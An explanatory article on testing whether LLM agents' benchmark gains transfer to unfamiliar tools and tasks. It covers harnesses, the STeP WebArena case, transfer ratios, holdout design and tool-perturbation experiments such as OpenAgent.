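# Testing whether an LLM agent's benchmark gains carry over to unfamiliar tools

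## What an agent transfer test compares

An agent transfer test measures whether an improvement to an LLM agent holds up when the tools and tasks change. An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) combined with software that lets it act over many steps, for example by searching a website, editing files or running commands. Developers usually track progress on a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with automatic scoring. A higher score can mean that the agent has become better at the kind of work the benchmark samples, or that it has become better suited to that benchmark's particular tools, recurring task wordings and scoring program. Developers cannot tell which from the benchmark score alone, so a transfer test also runs the agent with different tools and tasks.

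### The agent: a model and its harness

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text. It keeps no memory between calls and cannot carry out the actions its output describes. The harness is the software that adds these abilities, and it consists of the prompts, tools, memory, control flow and checking routines around the model. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open AI models, gives the common formula agent = model + harness. Some writers say "scaffold" instead of "harness", while others use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the code that runs the loop. The broad sense of "harness" is more useful for transfer tests because any of these parts can contain knowledge of a benchmark. An agent's architecture is the design of its harness, as distinct from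 the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

The agent calls tools in a loop. The harness sends the model a text containing the task, a record of what has happened so far and a list of tools, called the tool set. Each tool has a name, a description, arguments and a result format. The model outputs a structured request, such as a click on page element 1582. The harness parses the request, runs the matching function, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model outputs a final answer or the harness reaches its step limit.

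A benchmark score therefore describes a model and its harness working together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also points out. Changing the harness can change the score considerably. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a software-repair benchmark, under a standardized harness and 55.4% under Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. Which harness works best can depend on the model. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports a comparison of three harnesses in which each had the highest pass rate with some model, but no pair of harnesses differed when averaged over seven models. The effects were real for particular pairings, and their direction changed with the model. Crediting a gain to either the harness or the model's weights therefore requires keeping the other fixed.

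### The benchmark: tasks, tools and a grader

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for agents that use websites. It includes working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, along with a map and other aids. Its tool set imitates a browser, so an agent can click, type, scroll, switch tabs or go to a web address.

The 812 tasks come from 241 templates, about 3.3 tasks per template. One template asks the agent to create an account on one site identical to the user's account on another, and the benchmark fills in the site names. A program called the grader decides whether an attempt succeeded. For questions, it checks whether the agent's answer matches a reference answer exactly, contains required phrases, or means the same as the reference answer, as judged by GPT-4. For tasks that change something, it inspects the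 site's database or pages afterwards. The best GPT-4 agent Zhou and colleagues tried solved 14.41% of the tasks, while humans solved 78.24%.

The usual measure is pass@1, the share of tasks an agent solves on a single attempt. Because a model's outputs vary between runs, Anthropic recommends attempting each task several times to get a steadier estimate.

Templates let benchmark designers write many tasks with little effort, and fixed sites make results reproducible. But the same page layouts, web addresses and task wordings recur across hundreds of tasks, so a developer who studies them can write them into the agent.

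### The case of STeP

In mid-2024, the agent STeP led the WebArena leaderboard with a score of 35.8%, more than double that of the best agent in the original WebArena paper and over ten percentage points ahead of the next entry. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, found that it used policies hard-coded for the benchmark's tasks.

In *SteP*, Sodhi, Branavan and colleagues (2023) wrote 14 policies for WebArena, each a prompt with instructions for one kind of subtask. By their count, the policies cover at least 50 of 170 task types. The agent keeps the active policies on a stack. The policy on top can act on the web page, call another policy, or finish and return its result to the policy below.

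Several WebArena tasks involve a forum user's profile, which one policy tells the model to find by adding '/user/user_name' to the site's current address. Another policy tells it to sort products by adding a price parameter to the shop's web address. A third warns that the map cannot handle the abbreviation "CMU", for Carnegie Mellon University. A fourth states that the delivery address on an order cannot be changed and gives the exact reply to return. These are facts about WebArena's sites, and any of them could be false on another site.

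Kapoor and colleagues called the profile rule brittle because it stops working when the site changes its address structure. They added that the risk compounds when a task needs dozens of policy calls. For example, if each of 20 calls worked 98% of the time, all 20 would work in only about two attempts out of three. They predicted that STeP's accuracy would be "drastically lower" on completely new websites, but gave no measured score for it on such sites.

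STeP's developers wanted composable policies for fixed tasks known in advance, and the design makes sense for that purpose. Kapoor and colleagues described this goal as "orthogonal" to what the leaderboard seemed to measure. Sodhi and colleagues themselves listed manually defined policies as a limitation, because each new domain needs someone who knows it to write new ones. Kapoor and colleagues placed the responsibility mainly on benchmark developers, because WebArena had no held-out tasks that would have exposed the difference. The leaderboard could mislead people who used it to choose an agent for real websites.

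Sodhi and colleagues also tested a baseline that put the instructions and examples from their policies into a single prompt, up to a limit of 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). It solved 23% of tasks, compared with 33% for the stack of policies and 15% for the best earlier agent in their comparison. So the architecture seems to have added something beyond the site-specific content of the prompts, at least on WebArena.

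They also used the stack on MiniWoB++, a set of simpler web tasks, where it reached 96%, compared with 72% for a single prompt with examples. However, it used seven policies written for that benchmark. In a small trial on three live airline sites, with ten runs on each, demonstrations from one site were enough for the agent to work on the other two. This is decent evidence that the design is reusable once someone supplies suitable policies. A transfer test would instead measure how the WebArena agent does on a new site with its policies unchanged.

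The evaluation behind the 35.8% figure also had errors. Kapoor and colleagues found that it left out eight tasks, that some logs marked failed tasks as solved, and that the forum's limit on posting affected 30 of its 129 tasks. Some of these errors raise a score and others lower it. Sodhi and colleagues' own paper gives 33.5%.

### What developers can fit to a benchmark

STeP is an example of a harness that people tuned by hand. Training can also fit the model's weights to a benchmark. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and a training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. This reinforces any regularity that raises the score, whether or not it is useful elsewhere. According to Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, such regularities include tool schemas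 (the formal descriptions of each tool's name and arguments), the way the grader parses answers, and task templates.

Developers can also tune the harness with an automatic search, in which a program proposes changes, runs the altered agent on benchmark tasks and keeps the versions that do well. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) reports that harnesses found this way may hard-code a benchmark's solutions. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write the agent as A = (M, H), where the search changes the harness H but not the model M.

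In all three cases, the worry is overfitting, meaning improvement that depends on features peculiar to one benchmark and disappears without them. The cases differ in how easily an outsider can spot it. Kapoor and colleagues could find STeP's address rule by reading its prompts. A harness found by automated search can also be read, although nobody may have chosen its shortcuts deliberately. Model weights can't be read this way, so the evidence has to come mostly from how the trained agent performs and behaves.

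### Gains and the transfer ratio

An agent's native benchmark is the one its developers used to build, tune or train it. The simplest check is an in-distribution holdout, a set of native tasks that the developers keep out of tuning and training. Mehta and colleagues, for instance, trained on 363 of their 403 usable tasks and held out the other 40. A holdout detects an agent that has only memorized the answers to its training tasks. It is much weaker against other kinds of fitting to the benchmark, because the held-out tasks share the same tools, templates and grader. STeP's rule for profile pages, for example, would work as well on a held-out WebArena task as on a familiar one.

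An external benchmark is one whose tasks and grader played no part in developing the agent. Mehta and colleagues kept external tasks and graders out of training, and did not use external scores to set the reward, choose the training settings, pick the final version or decide when to stop. Even so, the separation was not total. Their training environment reused some tools from Toolathlon, one of their five external benchmarks, and they had looked at Toolathlon results when choosing which model to start from. (How far an external benchmark should differ depends on how general the agent is meant to be.)

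An agent transfer test compares gains across benchmarks. The gain is the changed agent's score minus the baseline agent's score on the same benchmark, in percentage points. The transfer ratio is the gain on the external benchmark divided by the gain on the native one. For example, a team might redesign an agent's harness and run the old and new versions on both benchmarks.

| Invented example | Native benchmark | External benchmark |
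|---|---|---|
| Baseline agent | 40% | 30% |
| Agent with new design | 60% | 33% |
| Gain | 20 points | 3 points |

The transfer ratio is 3 / 20 = 0.15. A ratio of 1 would mean the new design gained as many percentage points on the external benchmark as on the native one. A ratio of 0 would mean no external gain, and a negative ratio with a native gain would mean the new design did worse than the old one on the external benchmark.

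The new agent's fall from 60% to 33% is hard to interpret without a baseline, because the external benchmark may simply be harder. The old agent, which has none of the new design's possible shortcuts, also falls, from 40% to 30%. The new agent falls 17 points more than the old one (27 versus 10), so its gain over the old agent shrinks by 17 points, from 20 to 3. Comparing gains over the same baseline removes the effect of any added difficulty that lowers both agents' scores equally. But if both agents score close to zero or close to 100% on the external benchmark, there is little room for any gain to appear.

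Image recognition has a well-known precedent. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets for two standard image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures closely. Accuracy dropped significantly on the new images, but the ranking of the models stayed almost the same. Each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to more than one point on the new, which in the terms used for agents is a transfer ratio above 1. The paper attributes the drop to slightly harder images rather than to years of overfitting to the old ones.

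Raw scores can also make transfer look better than it is. The model that Mehta and colleagues trained scored 27.5% on their in-distribution holdout and 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. Before training, it had scored 10.0% and 20.5%, so it gained 17.5 points on the holdout and 5.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a ratio of about 0.33. Across the five external benchmarks, the untrained model's scores ranged from 20.5% to 55.7%, so one can infer very little about transfer from the level of a score.

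The ratio is only as reliable as the native gain in its denominator. On a 40-task holdout, a rise from 10.0% to 27.5% means solving 11 tasks instead of 4, and two tasks more or fewer would shift the ratio noticeably. When the native gain is close to zero, the ratio means little. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, one automatically searched harness gained 0.8 points on its native benchmark and 2.6 on an external one, a ratio above 3. But the original agent's score had a standard deviation of 3.1 points across passes through the native tasks, so the 0.8 could easily be noise. It is therefore better to report both gains alongside the ratio.

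## Choosing the tasks and tools to hold out

Kapoor and colleagues say that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out tasks should differ from the ones its developers worked with. For example, if an agent does well on a Python benchmark but cannot program in any other language, this is a problem only if someone intends to use it for other languages.

### Levels of generality

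In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues sorted 17 agent benchmarks into four levels and counted how many had a suitable holdout. A benchmark's "distribution" is the population of tasks it samples from.

| Level | What the benchmark covers | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | One task under fixed conditions, such as US grade-school math problems | New samples from the same distribution | 1 of 1 |
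| Task-specific | One task under changing conditions, such as booking flights on a site whose layout changes | Samples from a different distribution | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | Any task in one domain, such as web browsing | Whole kinds of task | 1 of 8 |
| General-purpose | Tasks in several domains, such as web browsing and robotics | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Only five of the 17 benchmarks had a suitable holdout, and seven had none. Mind2Web, a test of web agents, was the only domain-general benchmark that qualified. It held out two broad categories, Information and Service. AlfWorld, a set of household tasks, held out new rooms and new task instances, but its test tasks were of the same six types as its training tasks. Kapoor and colleagues suggested holding out some of the types instead. The count involved some guesswork because many developers had not stated how general their benchmark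 was meant to be. It was also generous, since a stated plan to create a suitable holdout was enough to qualify.

Newer benchmarks do somewhat better. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench had no holdout in 2024, although its developers planned to add domains. Its successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025), added a telecom support domain. Telecom can serve as a held-out domain for an agent built on the older airline and retail tasks, but it is public, so developers can tune on it too. Kapoor and colleagues recommended keeping holdouts secret to prevent such tuning. Some newer benchmarks include programs that generate tasks, so a tester can make new ones and keep them private, but testers often still have to construct the holdout themselves.

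The main options, ordered from most to least similar to the native benchmark, are new tasks with the same tools, new sequences of those tools, a new field of work, new tools in the same domain, and new tools in a new domain.

### New tasks with the same tools

The easiest option is an in-distribution holdout. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) splits the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 into 36 for development and 53 for testing, with the two sets balanced by difficulty. Each test task is worth 1.9 percentage points, so a small gain may reflect only one or two tasks.

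A random split of the tasks mainly detects memorized solutions. It does even that poorly if the benchmark generates its tasks from templates, as WebArena does, because near-copies of the same task end up on both sides. In that case, the tester should hold out whole templates.

A different benchmark may still use familiar tools. For example, two benchmarks of terminal work may have different tasks and graders but give the agent the same terminal. The difference in tasks can still be useful. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that the tasks in existing terminal benchmarks often differ from what developers do, so high scores may not reflect competence at routine work.

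### New sequences of the same tools

Benchmark tasks can also share a sequence of steps. In a customer-service benchmark, many tasks might require the agent to look up a customer, look up an order and then issue a refund. An agent can learn this sequence without being able to combine the same functions in other ways.

Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, built a test of this for τ²-Bench. Authors usually write a scenario first and then work out which tools it needs. TASTE, their method, starts from the tool sequence. It samples sequences from a model in which the choice of each tool depends on the two before it:

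P(next tool | previous two) ∝ (S⁺ / (S⁻)^λ)^T

Here S⁺ measures how often the tool followed those two in plausible sequences, and S⁻ measures how often it followed them in implausible ones. The weight given to implausible sequences is λ, and T is a temperature that decays during training. An LLM judges whether each sampled sequence could solve a realistic request, and the program uses that judgment to update its counts. The model learns, for example, to avoid changing a reservation after canceling it. On the airline domain, 86.7% of its sequences were plausible, compared with 6.7% when the tools were chosen at random.

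TASTE then groups 2,000 sampled sequences by similarity and picks one representative from each group. An LLM writes a user request and database records to fit each sequence. To check the task, another agent tries to solve it with the correct tool calls as hints, but shuffled and with some arguments missing. Finally, an LLM makes the task harder by making the simulated user vaguer or less cooperative and adding decoys to the database, such as a fully booked flight on the route the user wants.

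The result, τᶜ-Bench, has as many tasks as τ²-Bench in each domain but covers far more combinations of tools. Agents did much worse on it. With GPT-5.2 playing the user, Gemini-3-Flash fell from 82% to 56% on airline tasks, from 87% to 55% on retail and from 94% to 61% on telecom. (The paper also gives a figure of 28% for this agent, but that counts only airline tasks solved in all three attempts. Its score on the original tasks by that measure was 68%.)

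Keren and colleagues conclude that high scores on existing benchmarks often reflect saturation rather than robust ability. But their test changed both the tool sequences and the difficulty. When they compared tasks before and after the hardening step, the hardening alone cut success rates by 36–55% in relative terms, enough to account for most or all of Gemini-3-Flash's drop.

Comparing two agents is more informative, since both face the added difficulty. With Gemini-3-Flash simulating the user, Gemini-3-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored 72% on the original airline tasks, but on the new ones Gemini-3-Flash scored 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64%. However, such comparisons can depend on which model simulates the user. On the new airline tasks, GPT-5.2 beat Gemini-3-Flash by 49% to 34% with one simulated user and lost by 34% to 56% with the other. A transfer test based on TASTE should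 therefore include the tasks from before the hardening step, and preferably more than one simulated user. This is affordable, since Keren and colleagues put the cost of generating and checking a task at about $2.50. The test would still keep the original tool names, result formats and grader.

### A new field of work

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, kept the type of task and changed the academic field. They started from CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent receives the code and data behind a research paper and must get the code running and answer questions about the results. The papers come from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. Once agents scored close to 100%, the agents' logs showed that 15 tasks had errors and that 20 could be answered from existing files without running the code. Nadgir and colleagues fixed or removed these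 tasks and added ten more to make a 39-task version, CORE-Bench v1.1.

The researchers built CORE-Bench OOD ("out-of-distribution") for the new fields, starting with 30 candidate tasks from the same period as CORE-Bench Hard. They ran three agents on these and read the logs, then removed 12 tasks, edited eight and added six, leaving 24. They then ran 12 more agents, examined the failures, removed five more faulty tasks and regraded one. The final 19 tasks are ten from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science.

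All 12 agents used the same harness, OpenAI's Codex CLI. They differed in the model, how much reasoning it did, and how many subagents (extra copies of the agent) the harness could run in parallel.

| Model and reasoning effort | CORE-Bench v1.1 | CORE-Bench OOD | OOD tasks solved, of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium | 84.6% | 89.5% | 17 |
| GPT-5.1, medium | 87.2% | 94.7% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 94.9% | 100% | 19 |
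| GPT-5.3-Codex, medium | 97.4% | 89.5% | 17 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 92.3% | 84.2% | 16 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 94.9% | 89.5% | 17 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 97.4% | 89.5% | 17 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 97.4% | 100% | 19 |
| GPT-5.4, medium, up to 1 subagent | 94.9% | 94.7% | 18 |
| GPT-5.4, medium, up to 3 subagents | 97.4% | 89.5% | 17 |
| GPT-5.4, medium, up to 6 subagents | 92.3% | 84.2% | 16 |
| GPT-5.4, medium, up to 9 subagents | 97.4% | 84.2% | 16 |

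The average score was 94.0% on v1.1 and 90.8% on the new fields. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that saturation carries over to other disciplines. They support this with a test of whether the best and fifth-best agents differ significantly. The test treats two scores s₁ and s₅ as indistinguishable if

s₁ − s₅ ≤ 1.96 × √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

where n is the number of tasks. The formula divides by √n where the usual one divides by n, so it treats 19 tasks as if they were about four. The observed gap was 10.5 points and the limit was 28.8. This is very lenient: by the same formula, a fifth-best agent that solved only 11 of the 19 tasks would have been indistinguishable from a perfect one. The better evidence is simply that every agent solved at least 16.

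This is decent evidence that high performance carries over, but much weaker evidence about gains. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, the score rose by 10.3 points on v1.1 and 10.5 on the new fields, a transfer ratio of about 1. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.3-Codex, it rose by 12.8 points on v1.1 and not at all on the new fields, a ratio of 0. The difference between these ratios comes almost entirely from two out-of-distribution tasks.

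The change of field was also modest. Computer science was already in the original benchmark, and economics is close to the social sciences, so only 15 of the 19 tasks are clearly from new fields. The agents still worked through a command line and answered the same sort of question. The last round of corrections examined only failed attempts, so it was more likely to find faults that lower scores than faults that raise them. Because Codex CLI is a general coding harness, its results may not carry over to a harness tuned for CORE-Bench.

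### New tools, in the same domain or a new one

A test can also give an agent familiar work but unfamiliar functions. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on customer support for a fictional seller of PC parts, using 23 tools that included functions for searching orders and processing returns. They then tested the model on other benchmarks, including the retail part of τ²-Bench, where the agent does similar work with different functions.

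A model that had only learned how CoreCraft's functions behave should gain little on τ²-Bench. But it could gain by learning how retail support usually goes, for instance that it helps to look up the customer's order before searching for advice. That knowledge is useful but would not help much outside customer service. A lack of gain would be ambiguous too, because the tasks and grader differ along with the tools. Isolating the effect of the tools requires changing them while keeping the tasks the same.

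When the tools and the domain are both new, knowledge of the old ones is much less useful, so a gain is the strongest evidence of general improvement. If there is no gain, the result is the hardest to explain, because the agent may lack knowledge of the new domain or the tasks may be too hard for both versions of the agent.

*AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses escape-room puzzles, which are far from ordinary work. A program links tools and items so that one tool's output becomes another's input, and an LLM writes clues that partly reveal the links. Some items stay hidden until the agent solves earlier steps. The difficulty level is the number of linked tools and items, from 5 to 25.

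At level 5, people solved 98.3% of the puzzles and GPT-5.4 solved 96.7%. At level 25, people solved 80.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 60.0% and GPT-5.4 solved 43.3%. Guo and colleagues attribute the models' steeper decline partly to poor transfer away from familiar task templates. Their data do not really show this, because the tools are just as unfamiliar at level 5, where the best models came close to human performance. The levels differ in chain length, and the logs show agents increasingly using tools too early or passing on the wrong values. Distinguishing poor transfer from trouble with long chains would require a matching set of long tasks with familiar tools.

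### What tools the common external benchmarks provide

Several external benchmarks appear repeatedly in transfer studies, including the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which mainly tests whether a model chooses the right function and fills in its arguments correctly.

| Benchmark | Tools | Tasks | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon | 604 functions from 32 applications | 108 | Final state, with a separate script for each task |
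| τ²-Bench | Customer-service functions for an airline, a shop and a telecom company | 278 | Final state of the database |
| BFCL | Functions defined within each test | Over 2,200 | Function calls or, in multi-turn tests, the final state |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | A terminal | 89 | Test programs run on the agent's work |
| AgentEscapeBench | Puzzle tools from 32 templates | 270 | The final answer |

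Toolathlon, introduced in *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), has the widest range of software, from everyday applications such as Google Calendar to professional ones such as Kubernetes, which manages clusters of computers. The agent reaches most of them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to software. Each application's functions are provided by a program called an MCP server. The harness loads only the servers relevant to a task, but it loads all their functions, so the agent sees about 70 on average and has to ignore many. Instructions are often vague, so the agent has to work out the details from existing files and records. When the benchmark was released, the best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, solved 38.6% of the tasks.

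In τ²-Bench, the agent has to follow a company's policy while talking to a simulated user. In the telecom domain, the user has tools too, so the agent has to guide the user through some of the steps. Barres and Dong found that agents performed significantly worse when they had to do this than when they worked alone. The telecom score is therefore partly a measure of communication and may not fully reflect a gain in tool use.

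BFCL tests are much shorter than Toolathlon's. Li and colleagues found that Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 3.8 turns of tool calls in the multi-turn part of BFCL's third version, compared with 26.8 on Toolathlon. The fourth version, BFCL-V4, adds web search and memory tasks. A transfer study should specify which version and part it used, because a gain on single function calls is different evidence from a gain on longer tasks.

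Terminal-Bench has the simplest interface but perhaps the most varied tasks. Its standard harness, Terminus 2, sends keystrokes to a terminal, where the agent can run any available program. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes tasks that include compiling code, training models and configuring systems. A coding agent will already know this interface well, so Terminal-Bench mostly tests such an agent on new tasks rather than new tools.

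### Checking for overlap

An external benchmark can have a lot in common with the native one even if its name and developers are different. The two are worth comparing in five respects before the test.

The tester can list the tool schemas, including every function's name, arguments, description and result format, and look for matches. CoreCraft and Toolathlon both use MCP, but MCP only standardizes how a server presents its functions, so the functions themselves can be entirely different.

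Tools with different names may run the same server code. Li and colleagues adapted many of Toolathlon's servers from open-source projects, which other developers can also use to build training environments. The training environment in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, for instance, reused some of Toolathlon's tools. Servers that share code also share its quirks. For example, one CoreCraft search function returns at most ten results and gives no warning that there are more. An agent that learned to ask for the next page would have an advantage on any server with the same limit. Each Toolathlon task has a file listing the servers it needs, so a tester can report separate scores for tasks with and without familiar servers.

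**Grader conventions.** In the CoreCraft study, Mehta and colleagues rewarded the model for each checklist item its final response satisfied. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark with 220 tools from 36 real MCP servers, also scores final answers against a list of factual claims. The scoring is meant to be independent of wordiness and style, but an agent that had learned to include every relevant fact might still score higher without using the tools any better. That habit would help less on Toolathlon, where scripts check what the agent did. Results also need to use the same measure to be compared. For τ²-Bench, *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) reports how often the agent told the user everything essential as well as how often it completed the task, while Keren and colleagues used only the final database state.

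**Task sources.** Two sets of tasks may share websites, code repositories, templates or authors. TASTE, for instance, starts from the tool sequences of existing tasks. All 270 AgentEscapeBench puzzles use the same library of templates, so if a developer tunes an agent on some of them, the rest are only an in-distribution holdout.

The model may have seen the benchmark, or something close to it, during pretraining, before anyone changed the agent. Public benchmarks can end up in training data, and each Terminal-Bench task comes with a reference solution. Even the strange puzzles in AgentEscapeBench use familiar operations, such as SHA-256 hashing and Base64 encoding, and are new mainly in how they combine them. Kapoor and colleagues consider this contamination less serious than overfitting in the harness, where developers can program knowledge of the test tasks directly into the agent. If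 the old and new agents use the same model, exposure may raise both scores, and its effect partly cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. It is a bigger problem when the new agent has a newer model, which may have seen a benchmark that did not exist when the old model was trained.

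## Changing the tools while the task stays the same

When a gain disappears on an external benchmark, a tester can narrow down the possible reasons by keeping the native tasks and changing one feature of the tools. For example, the harness can show the agent the tool `search_map_coordinates` under the name `lookup_location_latlong` and run the original function when the agent calls it. The data and the correct answers also stay the same. If the new agent's gain over the baseline agent shrinks, the new agent depends more on the old name than the baseline does.

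The baseline agent has to take the altered test too, as with an external benchmark, because the changes can make the test harder for any agent. A random tool name, for instance, gives an agent less information than a descriptive one.

### The OpenAgent experiments

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a detailed example, OpenAgent, in their ICML paper *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* They trained a small model in two ways and tested it under four kinds of shift: in the user's queries, the tools, the observations (what the tools return), and the domain, where the other three all change together.

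The agent answers questions about places in Beijing, such as what a named place's phone number is. It has 12 tools for looking up places and calculating distances and ticket prices, and each question takes one to six steps. Lv and colleagues replaced the real names and phone numbers with random strings so the model could not answer from memory. They used 6,050 questions for training and 880 about different places for testing.

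The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. One copy went through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example solutions. The other went through reinforcement learning, where 80% of the reward depended on a correct answer and 20% on the right format. With the original tools, the model's accuracy was 29.3% before training, 82.3% after supervised fine-tuning and 91.4% after reinforcement learning.

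The table gives accuracy after each change. The last two columns show how much of the training gain remained, calculated like a transfer ratio but with the altered tasks instead of an external benchmark.

| Change | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement | Gain kept, supervised | Gain kept, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% | 1 | 1 |
| Synonym for the tool's name | 30.0% | 78.5% | 87.7% | 0.92 | 0.93 |
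| Extra "1" in the tool's name | 29.2% | 66.9% | 90.9% | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Random identifier as the name | 21.6% | 66.8% | 79.2% | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Familiar name, use now forbidden | 20.6% | 40.8% | 64.3% | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| New argument key | 31.8% | 81.6% | 92.4% | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| New return format | 29.3% | 82.2% | 90.5% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Error message naming a replacement tool | 23.2% | 48.9% | 88.5% | 0.48 | 1.05 |
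| Empty result | 18.1% | 45.8% | 50.0% | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| New rule for a calculation | 28.0% | 68.9% | 92.3% | 0.77 | 1.04 |
| Reversed dependencies | 20.2% | 39.7% | 43.6% | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Irrelevant text in the query | 14.0% | 75.2% | 61.0% | 1.16 | 0.76 |
| New domain (medical) | 26.8% | 59.2% | 87.8% | 0.61 | 0.98 |

Several of these tests altered one tool at a time. For those, the table gives the results of altering the tool for adult ticket prices. The accuracy figures cover all 880 questions, many of which do not need that tool, so the effect on the questions that do need it is larger.

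### Names and descriptions

The simplest change replaces a name with a synonym. `get_adult_cost_by_name` became `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`, but the function behind it stayed the same. Both trained models lost about four points.

A smaller edit, which changed the name to `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`, did more damage. The supervised model's score fell by 15 points, and the share of its tool calls that were invalid rose from about 0.5% to 17%. The new name may have been so similar to the old one that the model kept producing the old one. But similar edits to the names of the distance and coordinates tools lowered its score by less than a point each, so a tester who renames only one tool could easily misjudge how sensitive the model is to renaming.

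Replacing a tool's name with a random identifier such as `Tool_r6t7` forces the agent to rely on the tool's description. Depending on the tool, the supervised model lost 14 to 22 points and the reinforcement-trained model lost 0 to 12. The model lost 6 to 8 points even before training, so some of the fall reflects harder tasks rather than dependence on the old names.

The hardest test of names kept a tool's familiar name but changed its purpose. The new description of `get_adult_cost_by_name` limited it to service fees, and a new tool calculated ticket prices. An agent that reads the descriptions should switch to the new tool, but the supervised model often did not, and its accuracy fell to 40.8%. In a similar test, the distance tool was described as a connection test that always returned the distance between Beijing and Shanghai. One agent called it anyway and gave the result, 300.0, as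 the answer to a question about two other places.

Lv and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning makes the model depend on tool names, while reinforcement learning teaches it what the tools do. The results mostly fit this. In the ticket-price test, the supervised model called the forbidden tool 23% of the time, and the reinforcement-trained model called it 5% of the time. But dependence on names cannot explain all of the reinforcement-trained model's losses. When the coordinates tool was forbidden, the model called it only 0.14% of the time, yet its accuracy still fell by 18 points. It also made fewer calls per question than usual, so it may have been stopping too early.

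### Arguments, results and rules

An agent can also depend on the form of its tool calls. The researchers renamed the key for the arguments from `args` to `arguments`, which made almost no difference to either trained model. Changing the return format also made almost no difference, but the change was mild. In the published example, `{"location": "116.35,40.22"}` became `{location is 116.35,40.22}`. An agent that copes with this could still have trouble with a long table or a log file.

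The two models differed far more when a result required a change of plan. In one test, the ticket-price tool returned an error message that named a replacement. The reinforcement-trained model switched to it and scored 88.5%, while the supervised model scored 48.9%. The supervised model had learned from examples in which every call succeeded, which may be why it often continued as if this one had too. When the tool returned an empty result with no suggestion, both models kept only about half of their gain. So reinforcement learning helped the model follow explicit guidance, but not notice a silent failure and work around it unprompted.

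Lv and colleagues changed the discount rule to test whether the models had memorized a calculation. The adult price was 0.5 times the original price in training and 0.1 times in the test, where the tool's description gave the new rule. The reinforcement-trained model adapted fully, while the supervised model lost 13 points. In one case, the supervised model had to work out the original price from a discounted price of 18.8. It wrote that 18.8 / 0.1 = 94, but the correct answer is 188. The model had evidently read the new rule, but its answer matches a rate of 0.2, the child discount in training.

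Reinforcement learning did not help with every shift. When the researchers surrounded the question with irrelevant chat, the reinforcement-trained model lost 30 points, compared with 7 for the supervised one. The study used only one small base model and one family of tasks, so it is hard to say how general the differences between the two training methods are. Studies that train in one environment and test in others give broader evidence.

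The reinforcement-trained model kept nearly all of its gain under the domain shift, which replaced the place lookups with medical ones. But each of the 12 tools had an exact medical counterpart, and the tools still depended on one another in the same way, so the change was closer to renaming the whole tool set than to moving to a new field of work.

### Reversed dependencies

Tools often have to run in a certain order because one needs another's output. In training, the agent could get a place's coordinates from its name, its phone number from its coordinates, and its name from its phone number. To find a phone number from a name, it had to look up the coordinates first. The test reversed these dependencies. For example, it replaced the tool that turned a phone number into a name with one that turned a name into a phone number. An agent that plans from the current tool descriptions would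 work out the new sequence of calls, while one that has memorized sequences would repeat the old one.

Both trained models scored poorly, at 39.7% and 43.6%, and each kept a little over a third of its gain. According to Lv and colleagues, both often acted as if the old order still applied, even though the documentation gave the new one. This suggests a model can learn what individual tools do but still memorize how to combine them. If so, a renaming test alone could make an agent look much more adaptable than it is.

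The cause is harder to isolate here than in the renaming tests because the reversal also introduced new names and changed how many steps some questions need. The supervised result is also unstable. The model scored between 13% and 17% after 200, 400 and 600 training steps, which is worse than before training, then jumped to 39.7% at step 800 for no obvious reason.

### Training on altered tools

Lv and colleagues also tried to make the supervised model less brittle. Their method, perturbation-augmented fine-tuning (PAFT), mixes altered examples into the training data:

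D_PAFT = (1 − α) D_clean ∪ α · G(D_clean)

Here D_clean is the original set of example solutions, G is a program that alters them, and α is the share of altered examples, normally 0.3. G inserts an unexpected tool result followed by a suitable response, inserts a fatal error followed by a refusal to answer, or rewrites the tools' names and documentation.

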